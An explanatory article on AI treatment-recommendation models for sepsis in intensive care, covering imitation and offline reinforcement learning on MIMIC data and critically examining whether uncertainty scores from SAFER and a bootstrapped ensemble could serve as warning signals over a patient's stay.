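# Uncertainty over a patient's stay as a safety signal in AI treatment-recommendation models for intensive care

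## How treatment-recommendation models work in intensive care

A treatment-recommendation model is a computer program that takes a patient's record so far and proposes the next treatment. In intensive care, the usual test case is sepsis, a dangerous complication of infection. For sepsis, the program typically proposes a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of a drug that raises blood pressure. It makes a new recommendation at every time step, which lasts one or four hours in the main studies. Some models also attach a score to each recommendation that measures the model's uncertainty at that step. Researchers have suggested that clinicians could track this score over a patient's stay as a warning signal. Whether this would work depends a good deal on how the models produce their recommendations.

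### Sepsis and its treatment

Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by a severe infection. Before Covid-19, it affected 250,000 people a year in Britain and killed 48,000 of them, according to *AI Clinician XP2*, Imperial College London's registry entry for a planned bedside study. In the United States, it kills more than 270,000 people a year, according to *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025).

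While antibiotics treat the infection, doctors have to keep blood flowing to the organs. Intravenous fluid adds volume to the circulation, and vasopressors raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the first-choice vasopressor, and guidelines suggest considering a second, vasopressin, if the pressure still responds poorly. A patient has septic shock if, after receiving enough fluid, they still need vasopressors to hold a mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg and have a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L, a sign that the tissues are under stress.

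The right dose changes as the patient's condition changes. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says that fluid should help at the very beginning but carries risks in excess. How much is too much depends on how the patient responded to the last litre, so doctors reassess every few hours and adjust the dose. The current international guidelines, the Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (2026), contain 129 statements, but they cover patients in general. The Imperial group gives the lack of individual dosing advice as its reason for building a model. Only 9 percent of treatment recommendations in intensive care are based on randomized trials, according to a figure cited in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020).

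Doctors measure how ill a patient is with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score. It assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six systems (circulation, lungs, liver, kidneys, blood and brain), for a total between 0 and 24, and higher totals are associated with higher mortality. Model builders use SOFA to help decide which patients count as septic and to describe patients to the model. In some models, lowering the score is also part of the training goal.

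### From patient record to states and doses

Most of the research uses MIMIC, a public database of anonymized intensive-care records from a single hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. One version, MIMIC-III, covers about 43,000 patients admitted between 2001 and 2012. A newer version, MIMIC-IV, includes later admissions.

*Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critical study of the field, describes the usual way of preparing patient data. Researchers take each patient's records from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, and divide them into at most 18 four-hour windows. Each window is one time step, and the patient's state at that step is the values of 46 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Researchers sort the fluid given in each window into five dose classes and the vasopressor into another five, so every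 treatment decision is a choice among 25 combinations. A patient's states and treatments, in order of time, form a trajectory. In _Offline Deep Q* Estimation with Diffusion Models_ (2026), a training set of 5,000 patients yields roughly 85,000 such steps, about 17 per patient.

*medR* (2026) still uses the grid, with data from 7,501 patients in MIMIC-IV. The model by Kalimouttou and colleagues instead makes one yes-or-no recommendation an hour, for up to 120 hours, on whether to start vasopressin.

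Fixed time windows simplify the mathematics, but clinicians measure and treat at irregular times that depend on the patient's condition. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) object to this mismatch at length in *MedGym*. A model with four-hour steps combines a sudden fall in blood pressure and its treatment twenty minutes later into one row of data. An uncertainty score computed from such rows can change only once every four hours, which is slow for a patient in shock.

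### Copying clinicians or optimizing the outcome

There are two main ways to train a model on these trajectories. The simpler is imitation, in which the model learns to predict which treatment clinicians gave next. It outputs a probability for each possible treatment, and training raises the probability of the recorded one. In effect, the model recommends the treatment clinicians most often gave similar patients, so it reproduces their bad habits as well as their good ones. *SAFER* (Shen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model of this kind.

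Offline reinforcement learning has a more ambitious aim. It looks for the treatment with the best expected outcome, using past records only and never trying a dose on a patient. The researcher first chooses a reward, for instance plus 100 if the patient is alive after 90 days and minus 100 if not, as in a study of blood-sugar targets that Liu and colleagues review. Training then estimates the value of giving treatment *a* in state *s*:

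q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[v(s′)]

Here r is any immediate reward, v(s′) is the value of the next state, E is the average over the possible next states, and γ is a discount factor a little below 1 that makes later rewards count slightly less. Because survival is known only at the end of the trajectory, the calculation carries its value backwards one window at a time. The resulting rule, which assigns a treatment to every state, is the policy.

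The weak point is a treatment that clinicians hardly ever gave in a certain state. Its estimated value rests on very few cases and may be far too high by luck, and a procedure that picks the highest value will tend to pick exactly such errors. Luo and colleagues describe the common remedy, which is to subtract a penalty for straying from clinical practice. The policy π then maximizes

Σ π(a|s) · q(s, a) − τ · KL(π ‖ β)

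where β stands for the clinicians' own pattern of treatment and KL is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, zero when they are equal. With a very large τ the policy collapses into imitation. With a small one it follows the estimated values wherever they lead. Many of the models in use sit somewhere between, so the line between copying and optimizing is less sharp than the names suggest.

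Treatment-recommendation models for sepsis began with the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published in 2018. They grouped patients' measurements into a limited number of clusters, treated each cluster as one state, and chose 90-day mortality as the outcome to improve. They trained the model on 17,000 cases and then had it recommend treatments for 79,000 others, all from American records, as IEEE Spectrum reported in *“AI Clinician” Makes Treatment Plans for Patients With Sepsis*. They estimated that the model's choices were more likely than the doctors' to keep patients alive. The approach spread quickly. Liu and colleagues found 21 studies of reinforcement learning in critical care from 2010 to 2019, of which 17 dated from the last three years of that period and 16 concerned drug dosing.

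### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty is real variability in outcomes or treatment choices, which remains however much similar data is added. For example, a 60-year-old woman with pneumonia might be in her second day of septic shock, on a moderate dose of norepinephrine, with her blood pressure just below target. The training data might contain 800 time steps very much like hers. Clinicians gave more fluid in half of them and raised the norepinephrine in the other half. Some patients did well and some badly with either treatment. A model trained on these records will split its probability between the two treatments, and adding another 800 similar records would not change the split.

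If she also has a transplanted heart, and only four patients in the database do, the model will still produce a recommendation, perhaps a confident-looking one, but it will depend on what happened to those four. Retraining the model on a different sample of patients may change the recommendation. This is epistemic uncertainty, or model uncertainty. It comes from limited data or an imperfect model, and more relevant data could reduce it. The two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart in practice. If the clinicians in the 800 cases had disagreed because of a heart ultrasound that nobody entered in the database, their disagreement would look like pure variability even though the missing ultrasound explained it.

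If a model's uncertainty score rises during a patient's stay, it might mean that the patient is entering a state the model handles badly. The evidence for this proposal comes mainly from two retrospective studies, SAFER and a physiology-based ensemble by Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022). In both, uncertainty rose in patients who died and stayed low or fell in those who survived.

### Judging a policy from old records

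Nobody can go back and give the patients in MIMIC a different dose. To estimate how they would have fared under a new policy, researchers use off-policy evaluation. The method behind the AI Clinician's results, weighted importance sampling, gives every recorded patient a weight, which is the product over all time steps of

π(a|s) / β(a|s)

that is, the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the clinicians' practice. The estimate is the weighted average of the patients' outcomes. Patients whose doctors happened to do what the policy would have done count for a lot, and the rest for little.

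When trajectories are long, few patients receive the policy's recommended dose at every step. If the policy always names a single dose, one time step at which the doctor gave something else sets the patient's weight in the estimate to zero. Suppose doctor and policy agree at 60 percent of steps, independently, over 18 steps. Then about one patient in 10,000 (0.6 to the power of 18) keeps any weight, which is fewer than two out of 17,000. Real agreement is less regular, and analysts cap extreme weights or let the policy spread its probability over several doses, but the estimate can still depend on a small part of the cohort.

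Some other estimators replace the weights with a fitted model of outcomes, so errors in the model directly affect the estimate. Others combine the two approaches. These estimators do not agree well. Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on the sepsis data and found that the performance of reinforcement learning varied greatly with the evaluation method and the design of the reward. In some set-ups, a policy that chose treatments at random scored better than the learned policies. One favourable estimate, including the AI Clinician's, is therefore weak evidence by itself, though these results do not prove that the learned policies are bad. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) likewise warns that earlier work often relied on methods that risk overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluation.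 Some studies, such as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026), also report how often a policy agrees with the clinicians. Agreement is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a policy that improved on the clinicians' decisions would have to differ from them in some cases.

The standard estimators assume that the data contain everything that influenced both treatment and outcome. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration* considers this unlikely for MIMIC, because clinicians probably acted on information that was never recorded in the database. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) gives an example. Doctors lower a vasopressor when a patient recovers, but they also stop it when a dying patient moves to comfort care, and the historical data don't label which is which. Withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment can be common,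 with studies reporting it in 0 to 84 percent of patients who died in intensive care. A model trained on such data can learn withdrawal as a treatment for shock.

### Clinical evidence in 2026

*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Zhao, 2026) describes the field as "rich in policies but poor in intervention evidence". Recent models fit that description. In October 2026 a Korean and American team published VentPilot, which recommends ventilator settings, with data on 4,296 adults. Patients whose care more closely resembled its recommendations had 5.0 more ventilator-free days in one hospital's records and 3.1 more in another's. But no patient received treatment guided by the system, as *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) stresses. Sicker patients may be harder to treat as the model recommends, which could explain the difference.

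Vasopressin is a more instructive case because there is now a trial on a closely related question. Kalimouttou and colleagues derived a rule for starting the drug from 3,608 patients and tested it on the records of some 10,800 more. In the external records, the rule would have started vasopressin in 87 percent of patients, compared with the 31 percent who received it from clinicians, and at a lower dose of norepinephrine. Patients whose treatment matched the rule had lower odds of dying in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* (2026), in the German medical journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt, reported on a randomized trial in which earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes. This appears to be VASSPR. According to Peltan and colleagues' *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic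 Shock Pragmatic* trial, hospital units in VASSPR alternate between a lower and a higher threshold for adding the drug. A fixed threshold differs from the learned rule, which weighs many variables for each patient, so the rule itself remains untested in a trial. Still, the trial gives reason to doubt the retrospective result as evidence that starting vasopressin earlier is better.

The AI Clinician has come closer to clinical use than most treatment-recommendation models. In *AI Clinician XP1*, Imperial College London ran it in "shadow mode", showing batches of patient data to off-duty doctors so that its recommendations could not affect care. The follow-up study, XP2, was to run the model in real time in four intensive care units, to test the feasibility of a large randomized trial. XP2 was planned to include 64 participants and finish in June 2023, but its registry entry dates from February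 2023 and lists the study's status as unknown. *Challenges with reinforcement learning model transportability for sepsis treatment in emergency care* (Nauka, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) examined the model on emergency-department patients, whose care begins before the period covered by the intensive-care records used to train it.

Few randomized trials have tested decision support of any kind in intensive care. In *Artificial intelligence and computerized decision support in adult intensive care*, Munoz, Fernandez-Araujo, Ruiz-Cacho and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to November 2025 and found ten trials, five of which tested AI. Two reported lower mortality, one with a sepsis prediction model and one with an early-warning system. Such tools flag patients at risk but do not recommend doses.

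The closest prospective studies from 2025 and 2026 also don't test repeated recommendations of fluids and vasopressors. *Point of Care AI Assistance and Critical Care Outcomes* gives doctors a chatbot's diagnosis and treatment suggestions once, at admission. Seoul National University Hospital's *Generative AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support for Medical Intensive Care Unit Physicians*, a completed pilot, had physicians work some periods with a generative AI system and others without. The developers of AVA, a system for ventilated patients with sepsis, propose in *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* to check first whether clinicians can tell its recommendations from human decisions. A trial now enrolling in Pittsburgh, listed on ClinicalTrials.Veeva as *Real-time NOMA Evaluation*, tests the system that most resembles an uncertainty alarm. Its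 model scans the records of intensive-care patients and raises an alert when a clinician's behavior looks unusual. The investigators show some alerts at the bedside and withhold others to see whether the alerts change what clinicians do.

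## How the uncertainty of a single recommendation is calculated

Both studies behind the proposed warning signal calculate uncertainty with the KL divergence. SAFER, by Shen and colleagues, uses it to compare two sets of treatment probabilities, while *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) uses it to compare 25 forecasts of how a patient will fare. Both scores rose in patients who died, but the rise may mean different things in the two systems.

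### SAFER's two modules

SAFER is an imitation model with an extra part for uncertainty. At each four-hour step, it takes in 44 measurements that change over time, 5 fixed facts such as age and gender, and the clinical notes, which a language model trained on medical text converts into numbers. An attention network learns how much weight to give each earlier entry and combines the last eight steps into a list of numbers, the patient's representation *h*. A final layer turns *h* into a probability for each of the 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.

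Shen and colleagues train this network, the all-patients module, on all patients to predict the treatment that clinicians gave next. They then train a smaller network, the survivors module, to make the same prediction from the same representations, but only on patients who survived. They use survivors because their recorded treatments were probably sensible. When a patient died, the treatment may have been wrong, or it may have been right but not enough, and the record doesn't show which. If the two modules give nearly the same probabilities, clinicians treated patients like this one much as they treated the survivors among them. If the probabilities differ, it is because training on the patients who died changed the all-patients module's predictions.

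The uncertainty score κ is the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

κ(h) = Σ p_all(a|h) · ln [ p_all(a|h) / p_surv(a|h) ]

The sum runs over the possible treatments *a*, and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose there are only three treatments: give fluid, leave the doses alone, or raise the vasopressor. Early in a patient's stay, the all-patients module gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the survivors module gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The score is

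0.7 · ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 · ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.1) = 0.108 − 0.081 + 0 ≈ 0.03

A day later the patient is worse. The all-patients module now gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so it favours raising the vasopressor, while the survivors module gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and favours fluid:

0.2 · ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.3 · ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.2) = −0.183 + 0 + 0.458 ≈ 0.27

The score rises about tenfold from the early step to the later one. Shen and colleagues tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.4 for an acceptable score. The early step's score would be acceptable at all of them, and the later step's only at 0.3 and 0.4.

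The word "uncertainty" is a little misleading here, because κ does not measure how evenly each module spreads its probability. If both modules give each of the three treatments a probability of one third, κ is zero, even though neither favors a treatment. If one module puts 98 percent on fluid and the other puts 98 percent on the vasopressor, with 1 percent on each remaining treatment, each module looks very confident on its own, but κ is about 4.4.

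The direction of the comparison also affects κ. If the all-patients module assigns two treatments probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the survivors module assigns them 0.99 and 0.01, κ is 0.14. Swapping the modules lowers it to 0.07. κ therefore increases most when the all-patients module assigns a treatment a meaningful probability and the survivors module assigns it a probability near zero. This might happen with a treatment that clinicians gave mainly to patients who later died.

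### Whether the score must be higher in patients who died

Shen and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that κ is higher, on average, in patients who died. Their Theorem 4.1 has two conditions. First, the representations of patients who died must be distributed differently from those of survivors, which is almost certainly true, since people who die in intensive care tend to be sicker. Second, the survivors module must be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in *h* can change its output only by a proportionally small amount. The theorem then concludes that the average score of the patients who died exceeds the survivors' average by at least some constant c > 0. (The main text swaps the labels of the two groups, so the formula taken literally gives survivors the higher score. The proof in the appendix has them the intended way round.)

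The conclusion does not follow from these conditions. Suppose a hospital has 100 patients in mild shock and 100 in severe shock, and clinicians always give a low dose in mild shock and a high dose in severe shock. Ninety of the mild cases and 40 of the severe cases survive. Severe cases then make up 86 percent of the deaths (60 of 70) but only 31 percent of the survivors (40 of 130), so the patients who died and those who survived are distributed very differently. Yet both modules learn the same dosing rule, so the score is zero for every patient, and so is the difference between the averages. This happens because the score depends on how clinicians treat patients in the same state, while the theorem's conditions concern which states patients are in.

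Shen and colleagues pick a region G of representations in which patients who died are over-represented, which is legitimate. The error in their proof is the next step, where they assert that the two modules' probabilities differ by at least some amount δ everywhere in G because a smooth survivors module cannot match the all-patients module there. In the example above, the two modules match perfectly in G. If the gap δ existed, Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, would imply that κ is at least ½δ² throughout G.

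The proof has a separate problem with survivors, some of whom also have representations in G. Since κ depends only on *h*, and not on whether the patient lived, these survivors' scores must also be at least ½δ². Yet the proof treats their contribution as negligible, on the grounds that the survivors module gives almost the same output for a similar patient. This limits how much that module's output changes between the two patients, but it does not reduce the gap between the two modules' outputs.

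This second problem has a fix. Let G contain only states that are relatively more common among patients who died, and let π be how much larger G's share of states is for those patients than for survivors. If κ is at least ½δ² throughout G, and states outside G add no more than ε to the survivors' average, then the average for patients who died is higher by at least ½δ²π − ε. But this fix assumes a high score where deaths are concentrated, which is most of what Shen and colleagues wanted to prove. They suggest estimating δ and π from validation data, which would be a reasonable test, but they give no estimates.

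### What the survivors module learns

In the imaginary hospital, clinicians always gave the same treatment in the same state. Real clinicians vary. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, works out what a model learns when its training data contain only the cases that ended well. Applied to SAFER, and assuming that both modules learn perfectly, the result is

p_surv(a|h) = p_all(a|h) · S(h,a) / S(h)

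where S(h,a) is the survival rate among patients in state *h* who received treatment *a*, and S(h) is the survival rate of all patients in that state. Treatments with above-average survival gain probability in the survivors module, and the others lose it. Putting this into the formula for the score gives

κ(h) = ln S(h) − Σ p_all(a|h) · ln S(h,a)

So the score is zero if clinicians always choose the same treatment in that state, or if patients survive equally often whichever treatment they get. Otherwise it is positive and grows with the relative differences in survival between the treatments. Russo calls a closely related quantity "action-influence" and proves that it equals the size of the change from the original policy to the one learned from successes, if one measures it with a different divergence (chi-squared).

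Suppose clinicians treat half the patients in mild shock with fluid, of whom 90 percent survive, and half with a vasopressor, of whom 60 percent survive. Among the survivors, 60 percent had fluid and 40 percent had the vasopressor. The score is the divergence of (0.5, 0.5) from (0.6, 0.4), which is about 0.02. Every patient in that state gets this score, including those who survived. This contradicts the remark in SAFER's appendix that survivors' scores would be exactly zero if both modules were perfect.

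The order can even reverse, with survivors scoring higher on average than patients who died. Suppose 100 patients in severe shock, of whom 30 percent survive whatever the treatment, are added to 100 patients in mild shock, most of whom live. The score in severe shock is zero, so all the positive scores belong to the mild cases. Survivors then average 0.015 and patients who died average 0.005.

Unrecorded information can distort these survival rates, just as it can distort off-policy evaluation. If doctors gave the vasopressor to patients who looked worse in ways nobody recorded, the survival rate among patients who received it would be lower even if the drug helped, and κ would rise.

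There is still good reason to expect a higher score in dying patients, because of how much the two modules share. In Shen and colleagues' MIMIC-III cohort, 427 of 3,545 patients died (12 percent), and in MIMIC-IV 3,786 of 23,236 did (16 percent), so most of the all-patients module's training data comes from survivors. With perfect training, that module's probabilities in a given state are an average of the treatment probabilities for survivors and for patients who died, weighted by how many died. The two modules can therefore diverge much only in states where death is common.

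For instance, let clinicians treat survivors with the three treatments in proportions of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and patients who died in proportions of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Keep both patterns fixed and change only the share who died:

| Share of patients in this state who died | All-patients probabilities | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47, 0.30, 0.23 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0.35, 0.30, 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 0.23, 0.30, 0.47 | 0.22 |

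The score rises about seventyfold with no change in how clinicians treat either group. At least in theory, then, a patient's κ can rise just because the patient has reached a state from which more patients went on to die. κ would then be rising with the risk of death, which clinicians can already estimate in other ways.

Unlike these idealized modules, SAFER's actual modules have different architectures, so they would disagree somewhat even if they had identical data. Shen and colleagues also use the score in a further round of training, to give less weight to patients with uncertain labels. Where hardly any patients survived, the survivors module has almost no examples and must extrapolate, so a high κ there may partly reflect a lack of data.

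### Value distributions and their entropy

Nanayakkara and colleagues start with a model trained by offline reinforcement learning. Every hour, it recommends one of nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor, with three levels of each. They chose three levels instead of the usual five so that the data would include enough examples of each combination. The state contains 41 numbers, some of which describe properties of the circulation that were not measured directly. A simple physiological model, which treats the arteries as an elastic container with a resistance at the outlet, helps to infer these properties from blood pressure and heart rate. The reward is +15 if the patient leaves intensive care alive and −15 if they die there, with small adjustments during the stay for changes in the SOFA score.

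Ordinary reinforcement learning would estimate one number for each treatment, the average total reward. This number hides a good deal. An average of 9 could mean that almost every patient ends up near 9, or that 80 percent end up near +15 and 20 percent near −15. Nanayakkara and colleagues therefore estimate the whole range of possible totals and the probability of each, which is the value distribution. They use a method from Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, who replaced the usual equation for the average with one for the random total itself:

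Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · Z(S′, A′)

Here Z is the total reward from now on and A′ is the next treatment. The other symbols mean the same as in the earlier equation for q(s, a), with capitals for random quantities. Equality here means that the two sides have the same distribution. In practice, the network divides its probability among a fixed set of possible totals. The study's preprint, *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021), specifies 51 evenly spaced values from −18 to +18.

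For patients who died, the average value distribution had two peaks as early as 48 hours before death, and probability moved towards the lower peak as death approached. For survivors, most of the probability lay near the upper end. Only 1,828 of some 2.6 million recorded steps end in death, so the researchers sampled these steps and the hours before them more often during training. They acknowledge that this introduces bias, so the lower peak shouldn't be read as a calibrated risk of death.

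A natural measure of the uncertainty in a value distribution is its entropy, −Σ p · ln p, which is zero when one outcome is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With only two outcomes, survival and death, a 50 percent chance of survival gives an entropy of 0.69, an 80 percent chance gives 0.50, and a 2 percent chance gives 0.10.

This entropy measures how unpredictable the patient's outcome is, given what the model has learned. Bellemare and colleagues stress that the value distribution describes randomness in what happens, not uncertainty about how the environment works. Nanayakkara and colleagues also interpret its entropy as a form of environment uncertainty, which is close to aleatoric uncertainty. In their data, the entropy dropped drastically as patients approached death, while the model uncertainty described below increased. The drop makes sense because the outcome is no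 longer in much doubt once a patient has deteriorated beyond a certain point. An alarm triggered by high entropy would therefore tend to stop sounding in a dying patient's last hours.

### Disagreement among 25 models

To measure model uncertainty, Nanayakkara and colleagues ask how much the value distribution would change if they had trained on different patients. They draw 25 random samples of patients, each much smaller than the full training set, a procedure known as bootstrapping. They train a separate model on each sample. For a given state and treatment, the 25 models produce 25 value distributions, p₁ to p₂₅. The researchers average these into one ensemble distribution, p̄, and the score is the average KL divergence from it:

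u(s, a) = (1/25) · Σ KL( p_m ‖ p̄ )

They could also replace p̄ with the value distribution of a model trained on all the data. But when p̄ is the ensemble average, the score equals the entropy of the average distribution minus the average entropy of the members' distributions, as *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) explains. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of methods, describes this as the standard way to split uncertainty in two. The entropy of the average distribution is the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the members is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part.

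With two models and two outcomes, the division looks like this:

| Chance of survival (model 1, model 2) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.90, 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 0.02, 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.09 |

In the top row, both models give the patient an even chance of survival. Each forecast is as uncertain as it can be, but the two are identical, so model uncertainty is zero. In the middle row, the average forecast is the same, but the two models make opposing predictions. In the bottom row, both models predict death but assign it different probabilities. If a patient moved from the top row to the bottom one, both entropies would fall while disagreement rose, which is the pattern Nanayakkara and colleagues found before death.

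SAFER produces one κ per time step, whereas the ensemble gives a separate score for each of the nine treatments. Nanayakkara and colleagues use these scores to choose among treatments, by ranking them on

β · softmax(Q) + (1 − β) · G − λ · u

where softmax(Q) is the expected value rescaled so that the nine treatments add up to 1, G is the probability that clinicians would give the treatment, and u is the uncertainty score. The user sets β and λ. With β at 1 and λ at 0, the system follows expected value alone, and with both at 0 it imitates clinicians. A larger λ makes it avoid treatments on which the models disagree. One setting in the preprint has β at 0.8 and λ at 0.25. Among patients who died and whose records the researchers had held back from training, the average score was 0.36 for no treatment and 0.27 for a moderate amount of both. At that setting, the difference costs "no treatment"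 about 0.02. Nine treatments of equal value would get about 0.09 each from the first term, so the penalty can change the recommendation when expected values are close.

A bedside warning would need a single number, such as the average uncertainty over all nine treatments or the uncertainty of the recommended one. These two numbers could differ, because the models' predictions may vary widely for withholding treatment but be similar for giving a vasopressor.

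### How far disagreement reflects limited data

The preprint contains some evidence that the ensemble score rises when the training data contains few similar patients. For survivors, the score was about the same in the training set and the held-back set (0.089 and 0.086 for no treatment). For patients who died, it was 0.19 in the training set and 0.36 in the held-back set. The training data contained about nine times as many survivors as deaths, so a new survivor probably resembled many patients in it, while a new patient who died often didn't. The comparison is indirect because these patients also differed in how ill they were, but it fits the idea of epistemic uncertainty quite well.

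The size of the score also depends on how the researchers trained the ensemble. Most of the 25 models used as little as 40 percent of the patients, which would include at most about 730 of the cohort's 1,828 deaths per model on average. Each model went through its data only two or three times, partly to add randomness. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) separates variation caused by the choice of data from variation caused by randomness in training, whereas the sepsis score combines them. A score of 0.3 therefore has no fixed meaning, and a threshold chosen for one ensemble wouldn't apply to another with larger samples or longer training. The score also isn't comparable to SAFER's κ, which is a distance between treatment probabilities, even if both are 0.3.

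*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) raises a more basic objection. It proves that, in two idealized kinds of training, disagreement between models depends on the training procedure and not on the real epistemic uncertainty. In one, all the models converge on the same answer, so disagreement falls to zero while real uncertainty remains. In the other, disagreement is noise left over from the models' random starting values, and its size depends on a setting the researcher chooses. Neither case closely matches 25 short training runs on different samples of patients. Because resampling patients makes disagreement depend on the data, Young's results are a reason for caution here but don't show that the sepsis score is meaningless.

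Young also shows that more data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty. In the simplest example, a hidden factor determines the outcome in one type of case, but all the training data come from another type, where the factor has no effect. More data from the same source does not reduce the uncertainty, but a single observation of the missing type removes it. Similarly, if a hospital never starts vasopressin early, another ten years of its records would not show what early vasopressin does.

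Agreement among the models is weaker evidence than disagreement. *Simulation-based inference with deep ensembles* (2025) explains that two models with very different answers can't both be close to the truth, but models that agree may all have the same wrong answer. All 25 sepsis models learn from the same hospital's records. If unlabelled withdrawals of treatment make stopping a vasopressor look deadly in those records, every sample contains the same misleading pattern, and the models could agree closely on a wrong answer.

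Ensemble disagreement may also stay low for an unfamiliar patient. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which concerns models of engineering simulations, points out that ensemble disagreement does not explicitly compare a case with the training data. The score rises for an unusual case only if the models happen to extrapolate differently.

### Three patients under both scores

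The woman with pneumonia from the previous section had 800 similar time steps in the data, split evenly between two treatments. A model trained on 40 percent of patients would still have about 320 of those time steps, so the models in the ensemble should largely agree and the ensemble's score should be low. The entropy of her value distribution could be high, since those patients' outcomes varied. SAFER's κ would depend on whether the two treatments had different survival rates. If the rates were similar, κ would be close to zero, even though clinicians were evenly split.

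If she has a transplanted heart, there are only four similar patients in the data. With samples of 40 percent, about three of the 25 models would have none of the four in their training data, and most of the others would have one or two. The ensemble would probably disagree more, unless all the models treated her as an ordinary pneumonia patient. SAFER might give her a low uncertainty score, and so no warning, because both its modules learned from the same four cases. If all four patients survived, the modules could give nearly the same probabilities.

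Suppose a man's doctors have just stopped his vasopressor because he is dying, and the data contain many such cases that nothing in the record distinguishes from other patients in severe shock. Few survivors in that state had their vasopressor stopped, so the all-patients module gives stopping it a much higher probability than the survivors module does, and κ is high. The ensemble has many examples to learn from, so its members could all predict a poor outcome, and its score would then be low. However, Nanayakkara and colleagues found that disagreement grew, on average, as death approached. They attribute this to the rarity of states close to death and the many different ways septic patients deteriorate.

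## How uncertainty changes over a stay, and whether it shows more than severity of illness

The case for tracking uncertainty over a stay is that two measures of it rise in patients who died. One is κ, the distance between the treatment probabilities of SAFER's two modules, and the other is the disagreement among the 25 forecasts of Nanayakkara and colleagues. But a dying patient's SOFA score usually rises too, and clinicians can already see that. An uncertainty score is worth adding only if clinicians can learn something from it about the patient or the model's advice that they could not learn from severity of illness.

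### A case study of 20 patients

Shen and colleagues present their curves as a case study in an appendix. They selected 10 patients who survived and 10 who died, with records of comparable length. At each time step, they had the model predict the next treatment from varying amounts of earlier history, computed κ, and averaged it within each group. The average stayed low and flat for the survivors, but for the patients who died it rose as their condition got worse. Shen and colleagues suggest that such a rise could identify patients moving into unfamiliar or high-risk states early enough for a human to step in.

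Ten patients in each group can illustrate the idea, but they are very few to base an alarm on. The case study sets no cut-off for a worrying score, so it gives no sensitivity (the share of dying patients an alarm would catch), false-alarm rate (the share of survivors who would set it off) or lead time. It also doesn't compare κ with SOFA or any other severity score.

Even a perfect result would be imprecise in a sample this small. If all ten patients who died crossed a cut-off and none of the survivors did, the 95 percent confidence interval for the sensitivity would still run from 69 to 100 percent, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 31 percent. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, and with the 16 percent mortality in SAFER's MIMIC-IV cohort, about 70 percent of the patients with an alarm would survive.

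An average over ten patients can also rise because of only one or two of them. If eight patients stay at a κ of 0.05 and two climb from 0.05 to 1.0, the average rises from 0.05 to 0.24. It would reach the same value if all ten climbed to 0.24. An alarm set at 0.2 would flag two patients in the first case and all ten in the second.

Shen and colleagues do not report how they chose the 20 patients or whether they excluded them from the training data. If they were included, some of the gap could be an artefact, because neural networks partly memorize the cases they train on. Both modules would have trained on the ten survivors and could reproduce their treatments, which would keep κ low. Only the all-patients module would have trained on the ten who died, so the two modules would differ more for them, even if their treatment had been ordinary.

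It is also unclear how close to death the rise came. SAFER's records stop at most 48 hours after the onset of sepsis, so for a patient who died a week later, any rise came days before death. Such an early rise would be encouraging for a warning signal, but confirming it would require the times of death.

### Uncertainty before death and before discharge

Nanayakkara and colleagues based their curves on a much larger set of patients. They lined patients up by the time left until they died in intensive care or were discharged from it, and averaged the scores at each hour. Disagreement among the models was much higher, on average, in patients who died than in survivors. It rose as death approached and fell as discharge approached. The entropy of the predicted outcomes differed less between the groups. It fell towards the end of the stay in both, with a sharp drop before death.

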